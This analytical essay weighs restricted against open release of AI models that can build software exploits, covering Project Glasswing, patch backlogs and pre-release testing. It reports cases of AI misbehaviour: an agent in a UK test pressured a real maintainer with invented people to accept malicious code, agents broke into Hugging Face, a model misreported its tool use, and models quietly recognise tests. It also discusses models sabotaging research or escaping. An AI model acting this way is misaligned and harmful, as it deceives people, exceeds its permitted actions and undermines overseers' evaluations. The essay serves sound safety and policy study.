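Critics of iterative deployment argue that misuse of a new ability can be corrected only until an open-weight model has it too. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in the spring of 2026 largely because it could build exploits from start to finish. By the end of August, Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also do this. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) then used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. They explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that an attacker could read files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. If criminals do the same, Z.ai can't ban them or take the model back, however much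 it learns from their attacks.

Supporters of release can cite the same lag. If an ability will be public in about five months anyway, withholding it prevents at most about five months of harm. In the meantime, the developer learns less about misuse, and people defending against it may have to do without the model. Harm that would have happened without the release also shouldn't count against it. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-2 when it noted that others could replicate the model.

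Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the subject after a wave of serious software flaws in October. He noted a report that cybersecurity incident responders were under strain, but thought this "seems like the system working".

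Papadatos probably has the stronger argument about hospitals, but neither argument establishes how much time a developer gains by withholding a model.

The lag may depend on what companies release. If public access helps rivals distil a model, releasing it shortens the lag, and a developer who argues that the ability will spread anyway is partly responsible for the spread. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public could not use. GLM-5.3 still arrived within five months of Mythos Preview, so one company's restraint did not hold the ability back for long. But Z.ai could learn from other American models, and nobody knows how long the lag would be if all the leading companies had withheld their models.

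## Limited release and the time defenders need

If an open-weight model will match a new hacking ability within about five months, developers can't keep that ability from criminals for long, but they can give it to defenders first. How much this helps depends on what defenders fix before the ability spreads.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer". She describes it as the limited time before widely available models catch up with the best ones, when people know what criminals will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

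Training the most advanced model costs more each year, but once one developer has reached a given level of ability, it becomes cheaper and cheaper for others to reach it. A government can track the frontier by watching a few giant computing clusters. To keep a fixed ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from criminals, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner therefore thinks that permanent restriction would be both invasive and ineffective, but that a delay is valuable if people use it.

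Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, and researchers can forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Much of the preparation, such as teaching water companies about likely attacks or planning how to recover from a large one, needs no AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly propose reducing the harm an ability does at a given level of spread, as well as trying to limit the spread.

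The buffer ends sooner for some actors than for others. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) models how falling costs steadily increase the number of actors for whom a dangerous ability is worth acquiring. A state agency would presumably acquire it well before a small-time fraudster. An open-weight release ends the buffer much more abruptly, because the fraudster can then download what the agency had to pay for.

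In 2026, the buffer for building complete exploits lasted about 145 days, from the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 to the end of August, by which time Z.ai had released the weights of GLM-5.3. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Organisations took a median of 43 days to install patches for flaws that attackers were known to use, according to Verizon's latest figures. Together, these steps take 57 days, leaving 88 to find, check and report a flaw.

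So defenders have enough time to deal with one flaw. But both repair times are probably too short, because they seem to leave out flaws that were still unrepaired. And when a model finds thousands of flaws at once, the same few people have to check and repair them all, so most have to wait.

### Who gets in, and on what checks

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The programme started with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and a report within 90 days on what it had learned.

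In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its restricted cybersecurity programme. They had to meet Anthropic's security criteria (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new members included power, water, health and communications companies, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, did not get full access until about the second week of June, two months after the launch (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

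When Anthropic announced this expansion, it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Days later, on June 9, it released Fable 5 to the public with strict classifiers and kept the less guarded Mythos 5 for trusted partners. The classifiers may have been nearly finished when Anthropic made the announcement, or it may have settled for a lower standard. If the classifiers had failed, the buffer would have lasted nine weeks instead of 145 days.

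In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the public models block most security work, while members of three tiers can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer blocks. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), identity checks and security requirements get stricter with each tier:

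| Tier | Meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Monitoring networks, responding to attacks, analysing malware | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins | Organisations only |
| Specialized Access | Includes the existing Glasswing members | Not stated in the announcement |

All members must let Anthropic retain their data, which removes one of the reasons earlier misuse went unseen. By December 15, Defense Access members must also adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys. That should make it harder for a thief to gain access with a key that a programmer left in an Android app.

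Since February 2026, OpenAI has offered vetted defenders looser safeguards through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. The tests of Astra showed that defenders OpenAI hasn't vetted can hardly use the model to write demonstration exploits.

Each new member also gives attackers another way in. Suppose every organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 40%, and with 200 members it is about 87%. The suspicion that a China-linked group had reached Mythos is only weak evidence of a leak, but a company that plans to give a model to hundreds of organisations should probably assume that at least one of them will let an outsider use it.

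### What Mozilla fixed

The best results so far come from Firefox, and they began before Glasswing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found its first flaw in the browser after 20 minutes. While three Anthropic researchers were confirming and reporting that flaw, the model produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, which covered 22 security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it had fixed in all of 2025.

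Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150. This is a success for limited release, because Firefox updates reach hundreds of millions of people who never had access to the model. Mozilla is an unusually good partner. It employs people to repair its own code, and it told Anthropic that its engineers valued reports with a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed patch.

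The same work shows how quickly an advantage for defenders can disappear. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, it built only two working exploits, and those worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. Ben Asher and colleagues warned that this gap was unlikely to last long, and it lasted about a month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* gives a comparable count of 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview.

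Anthropic reported in its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that other partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Most of these numbers come from the partners, and outsiders can't check them.

### The dispute over open-source flaws

Outsiders can check more of the work on open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, preserved the counts that Anthropic published in May, and Anthropic (2026) has updated them since:

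| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. The number of reported flaws without a patch grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At three a day, clearing that backlog would take roughly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This estimate overstates the patching needed, because some of the reports are false alarms, but maintainers still have to read them.

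Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, the most persistent critic of Glasswing, draws a harsher conclusion. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 published CVE entries from Anthropic's findings, up from 126 at mid-year. These were about 0.5% of all CVE entries published that year, and two had been exploited, up from one. He also counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure".

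The number of fixes is small, but the exact count depends on which of Anthropic's records one uses. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. By November the dashboard had gained 208 and the ledger 15. One likely reason is that Anthropic waits, normally about 45 days after a patch, before revealing a flaw's details in the ledger, so that users have time to update. If so, patching has been slow but hasn't stalled.

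Garrity also noticed that findings marked as duplicates had jumped from two to 1,670, and took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, which undermines his explanation. Anthropic had reported many of these repeats before it noticed them, so some projects apparently received the same bug more than once. The repeats also suggest that separate searches with similar models tend to find the same flaws. If so, an attacker with such a model would probably find many of them too. There is some better evidence for Garrity's worry about delay, since maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

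People also disagree about how many of the findings are real. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94.2% of them. That percentage includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, had examined 34 of Anthropic's 45 reports. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and nine were still undecided. Curl is only one program, and a heavily inspected one, so other projects may get better reports, but it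 is also the sort of program that Glasswing was supposed to protect.

I don't think the two exploited flaws tell us much either way.

If 1.3% of the 442 flaws were exploited, the rate Garrity found for AI-discovered flaws in general, the total would be about six. But many of the 442 are recent, and attackers may still use them. A low number would also be expected if early discovery were working, because its purpose is to let defenders repair flaws before anyone exploits them.

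In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers would read them too. Its ledger partly solves the problem by publishing a hash for each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. When Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed the text, but this doesn't prove that the flaw was serious or that anyone needed Mythos to find it.

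Anthropic now accepts part of the criticism. When it announced a new programme for critical infrastructure in October, it wrote that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the outside firms Anthropic hired to check findings had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000. The new service lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but gives more work to maintainers, some of whom had asked the company in May to slow down. Money for repairs may help more. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help maintainers, partly for patching flaws in widely used projects.

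Companies that repair their own code have patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source projects. A public model is evidently enough for many useful repairs, provided somebody has the time and authority to make them.

### How fast organisations patch

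A patch protects only those who install it. Verizon's annual report on data breaches (2026), which covers more than 13,000 organisations, found that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time. According to the report's patching figures, as quoted by CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

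These organisations were probably working at least as hard as the year before. CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more of these flaws. An organisation that repaired 38% of 100 flaws in the first year and 26% of 150 in the second would have repaired 38 and then 39. Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied over a billion repair records, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Verizon's report compares this to a treadmill that is speeding up.

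The data end in October 2025 (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so Mythos can't be responsible for any of this. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), Verizon's researchers mainly blamed organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching, and put less blame on attackers' use of AI. Defenders were therefore already falling behind when the buffer began, and a model that finds more flaws adds to their work before it makes them safer.

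Some organisations have sped up their updates. Mozilla, for example, now updates Firefox roughly weekly. If a fix goes out with the next weekly update, it waits three or four days on average, compared with the earlier median of 19 days. An attacker who can build an exploit within hours still has a few days to use it, but far fewer than before.

The US government has also shortened its deadlines. Garrity describes a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, that calls for repairs in as little as three days, depending on whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much damage it can do and whether the system is exposed to the public. Repairs within three days would have been soon enough for nearly all the PaperCut victims. But that is 40 days less than the median repair time in Verizon's data, so most organisations would have to change how they work to meet the deadline.

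Defenders often have reasons to patch slowly. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* points out that security teams test patches to avoid crashing their systems, and that many repairs require downtime. A hospital that installs every patch immediately may keep out an intruder but lose access to its patient records for a day because of a faulty update. Shorter deadlines make sense for the flaws attackers are most likely to use, but not for every flaw.

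Some equipment can hardly be patched. Power and water systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", as quoted in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026). Another CISA directive covers routers and similar devices that their makers no longer support, which owners may have to replace. A flaw can stay open in such equipment for years after it has been fixed in the underlying software. Mythos Preview found a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, a code library that billions of devices use. The maintainers fixed the library, but a device is protected only after its maker sends out an update and somebody installs it.

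Defenders of these systems have to adapt by limiting what an intruder can do. In May, Anthropic recommended safer default settings, a second login step and detailed records of network activity, because these measures help even when a patch comes late. None of them is new, and organisations can introduce them without waiting for access to any model.

Meanwhile, models keep improving. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude*, which described how an unreleased model had built five attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. Several of the attacks needed at most one click from the victim. Each new ability starts a new buffer while the same maintainers are still dealing with the backlog from the previous one.

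### Trusted users and real criminals

Critics can object that a small group of trusted users won't reveal how criminals would misuse a model. A bank's security team doesn't steal keys, invent a cover story or come back under a new name after a ban. Anthropic learned from a real espionage group what software attackers build around a model, and no Glasswing partner had any reason to show the company such software.

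Trusted testers can fill part of this gap, since those with Red Team Access carry out authorised break-ins and Anthropic keeps records of these break-ins. Criminals also continue to misuse the weaker public models, so a developer can study their methods and protect the stronger model in advance. This works better for methods that don't depend much on the model, such as splitting a task into innocent-looking steps, than for methods criminals would use only with a stronger model.

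Anthropic has learned a great deal about defence from Glasswing, though. It expected to help people find flaws, but discovered that checking and repairing them was harder. It then added bulk reports, opt-in scans and grants for repairs to the programme. This is the kind of feedback loop that iterative deployment is meant to produce, and it happened without giving criminals the model. But the changes mostly addressed a shortage of human labour, which a developer can't fix by updating a classifier.

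### Who gets protected first

Limited release also lets a private company decide whom to protect. Most of the first Glasswing partners were large American technology companies, which already had some of the best security teams in the world. A small hospital could not join, and even CISA waited two months for full access. Nobody elected Anthropic to make these choices, and it sells products to some of the organisations it chose.

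Anthropic replies that repairing widely used software protects everyone who relies on it. A small hospital gains more from a safer version of Windows or Linux than from access to a model that none of its staff can operate. This is a strong argument for starting with the makers of common software, but it doesn't help with programs that only one hospital uses, or with an old machine that nobody updates. Letting a government choose would not clearly be better, given how the US administration and Anthropic fell out over which organisations could use Mythos. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to this work. By October the company was accepting applications from individuals, which is fairer than invitations, but it still made the decisions itself.

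Defenders without access to the restricted model may fall further behind attackers, who act without seeking approval. How much these defenders lose by waiting depends on what the model adds. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, defenders can do most of that work with public models and lose little by waiting. Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits, which attackers need to break in and defenders need mainly to confirm that a flaw is real. Restricting that ability therefore hinders attackers more than it hinders most defenders. The exceptions are professional testers and small security firms, who need working exploits for their jobs and may have the most trouble proving that they can be trusted with them.

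## Learning without public release, and the cost of holding back

In the earlier calculation, the value of releasing a model early depended on p, the probability that closed tests would find a weakness without help from real attackers. Better tests raise p, which weakens the case for learning from public release. OpenAI, which has long argued that no set of tests can foresee everything, has produced one of the most promising recent improvements in testing.

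### Replaying old conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model on conversations that people had already had with an earlier one, a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. The researchers take a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lies about which tools the model used. If 30 answers in 100,000 fail, they predict the same rate after release. After release, they grade the new model's real answers in the same way and compare the result with the prediction.

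OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation's median forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For forbidden content, where OpenAI could compare the simulation with its older tests, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, little better than chance.

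The simulation was less useful when rates changed little between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's worked about as well overall. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to technical differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably fix. After the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do calculator hacking, they also found that the method would have revealed the behavior beforehand.

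Attacks are much harder to forecast. The researchers left out business customers, programs that use the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and everyone who had not agreed to share their data. Attackers' agents mostly work through APIs and coding tools, and a careful criminal would not agree to share data, so the sample probably contained very little agentic misuse. The simulation also keeps the user's side of each conversation fixed and stops after one answer, whereas a real attacker who meets a refusal rewrites the request or splits it up. Criminals will also ask a stronger model for things that nobody bothered to ask the old one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what models can do.

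Rare events are another problem. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and one such failure could be a serious attack. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming.

The researchers also extended the method to agents, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Running an untested agent on live systems would have been dangerous, so another model simulated the tools' responses. With enough information about the original session, the simulation was so realistic that a judge model mistook it for the real thing 49.5% of the time. A company could presumably replay recorded attacks in the same way, to see how much further the attacker would have got with a new model. This would show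 how well old methods work on new models, but not which new methods attackers would invent.

Deployment Simulation also needs conversations with an earlier model, which OpenAI has only because it released one. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, but their forecasts are off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. The method is therefore better seen as a way to learn more from each release before the next one than as a substitute for iterative deployment.

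### Red teams, test networks and employees

Human red teams adapt, so they are the best substitute for attackers when testing whether someone can break a safeguard. They are less useful for learning what criminals will choose to do. In 2022 OpenAI expected people to misuse its models for propaganda but found spam for medical products. A red team with the same expectations would have tested for propaganda.

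Testing a model on a simulated network shows what it can do without harming anyone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's test of the model on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI could learn this without a public release. But researchers could not have predicted from a simulated network that the PaperCut attacker would fully take over only 12 of 395 organisations, partly for lack of follow-up.

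Employees who use a model for real work over weeks run into problems that a short test misses, as OpenAI's employees did before the company paused an internal model. But unlike people trying to misuse the model, they have no reason to disguise what they are doing. A company also learns only from the use it monitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

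### Tests that reached real people

Closed testing, the supposedly safe alternative to public release, can also do harm. In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise with open internet access and the developers' safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

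The agents began acting this way on July 25. AISI's security team noticed on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour. As with misuse, nearly all the delay came from detection, even though AISI ran the experiment itself and had full records of what the agents did.

Anthropic found four incidents in hacking exercises that one of its partners had built. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also began with an evaluation.

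These incidents show that closed tests can cause some harm, which the earlier arithmetic left out. That harm is still likely to be much smaller than the harm from a public release, because testers can stop all their agents at once and nobody involved is trying to keep the attack going. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. AISI plans to restrict internet access and monitor its exercises live. But an agent without internet access can't do everything a real attacker's agent can, and it may more easily tell that it is being tested.

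### Models that recognise a test

Models are already good at telling tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into the two categories, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Simulating use by replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that reveal a test, at least in ordinary chat.

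A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer who looked only for unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

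It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on hazardous tasks. The model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused that difference and arose in every episode, the test would have missed more than a third of the unsafe behaviour. If it arose in only one in ten, the test would have measured 37.5% instead of 39%, which hardly matters. But suspicion may not be the cause, since the tasks that look most like tests may also be the ones where the danger is most obvious.

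*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which explicit thoughts about being tested had little effect on open-weight models, and another in which such thoughts made models less likely to act covertly.

In the AISI incident, the agent may have behaved worse because it believed it was in a test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent thought GitHub was probably real but apparently still assumed the developers there were part of the exercise. AISI says the evidence about what the agent believed is mixed.

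For misuse, the main worry is that a model will refuse a tester whose request looks artificial and then help a criminal whose request looks ordinary. Its refusals would then seem more reliable in tests than they are in real use. Separate classifiers should be less prone to this error, because they don't depend on whether the model itself refuses.

### The danger of keeping models inside

Even if a developer can learn a lot from tests, keeping a strong model inside the company may not be safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may try to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Tests just before release come too late to prevent any of this. METR wants companies to test models before using them widely themselves,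 and to tell the public more about how they use them.

Companies have since come to rely heavily on unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos and which it had no plans to release. Its staff used both Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding and other work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

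Outsiders have trouble judging such claims. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI-accelerated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence, including a survey about how people used the model, did not adequately support the conclusion.

By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their best models, and people at both were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Mills (2026) reported this in *Scoop*, based on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

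The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a model too dangerous for the public is much too dangerous to build its own successor. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes that no company use a model this way until the public has had it for at least 90 days. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a user making a bioweapon, nobody should trust them to catch a swarm of agents corrupting the next model's training data. He also expects public releases to lag further behind companies' internal models, because preparing a model for the public takes time away from research.

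Some evidence supports that last prediction. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, quotes Patel's figures from a leaked investor letter, which estimates that Anthropic's own use grew from under 10% of all Claude use in the first half of 2026 to about a third. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* guessed in 2025 that companies typically had a new ability for three to nine months before announcing it. The delay was shorter for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using on February 24 and the company announced six weeks later. But the public couldn't use anything similar until Fable 5 in June.

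Patel is right that weak monitoring is a bad sign, but a model can be too dangerous for strangers to use and still fairly safe for employees. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because criminals could have used it to break into computers, which its staff presumably don't want to do. A company can also keep full records of its own staff's work, and it doesn't have to deal with stolen keys or customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. AdamYedidia found most of the essay very convincing, but was less convinced that a quiet period in public would show a model to be safe for research. A model that has never had access to its successor's training data has had no chance to tamper with that data.

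*Beware delaying public deployment* argues more cautiously against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. It concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear and the long-run effect probably bad, since a large jump in public models would catch society unprepared. It also considers that rivals can use a released model to speed up their own research, which may be the biggest drawback of release. This seems to be the most defensible version of the argument, because it objects only to delay without a slowdown and doesn't require anyone to release a dangerous model.

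### Would early disasters help?

Others argue more bluntly that disasters are inevitable if models keep improving and nobody learns to control them. They think it is better for disasters to happen early, while models are weak, and alert people to the danger. They don't necessarily want companies to rush, since even an early disaster could cause great suffering, but they would rather see a dangerous model in public than have it secretly build its successor.

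One premise is that early disasters stay small. If an early disaster does a tenth as much harm as a later one would, it reduces expected total harm only if it lowers the probability of the later one by more than 10 percentage points. If it does half as much harm, it has to lower that probability by more than 50 points. If the later disaster was only 5% likely, no warning could achieve even the smaller reduction. The early disaster also has to be bad enough to change people's minds, but not so bad that it would have been better to avoid it. Models can already find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so nobody can choose in advance how much harm an early disaster will do.

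The argument also assumes that people will draw the right lesson. Mythos Preview was a warning of sorts, and it changed policy without a disaster or a public release. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the Trump administration had favoured very light regulation, but on June 2 it ordered federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. People who fear hidden models have good reason to dislike this order, because it lets companies keep using a model internally while the public waits.

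Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a lesson closer to theirs in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) identifies his two reasons as AI's growing role in building better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for that attack. So some of the most influential warnings of 2026 came from models that the public couldn't use. But people heard about them only because somebody disclosed them, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that the most capable systems could become increasingly invisible to the public and policymakers.

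Even a warning that reaches the right people may not change much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would make companies wait before using a new model to develop a better one. Patel puts the initial wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has promised 14 days, which Häggström (2026) considers hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) prefers pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown.

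The weakest premise is that releasing models reduces their use inside companies. Anthropic released several models in 2026, yet its internal share of Claude use more than tripled, according to an estimate in the leaked letter. Sales may even pay for more internal research. Patel's proposal would limit internal use through its ban on building a successor during the waiting period, which a government could impose without requiring a public release. Release would add scrutiny by millions of users, but outside experts can provide some scrutiny without it. METR, for example, has investigated the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration of research inside Anthropic.

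### What developers have learned only from attackers

Developers have learned most of what they know about their models' hacking abilities from tests. Researchers, not criminals, reported the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension.

Most of what developers have learned from real attacks is about how attackers behave. Anthropic learned what software attackers build around a model, how they use stolen keys to hide their identity, and how they respond to bans. A good red team could have guessed some of this, but it could also have guessed many other tactics, and a company can't build a detector for each one.

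Developers did not need to release their strongest models to learn this, because the attackers almost always used weaker ones. Developers could also test how much they still depend on real attacks for such lessons. OpenAI fixed its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, then published the forecast errors. A red team could do the same for misuse by recording, before each release, its forecasts of which kinds of attackers will come, what methods they will use and how soon they will succeed. If those forecasts were usually right, developers would learn little more from attacks on real victims.
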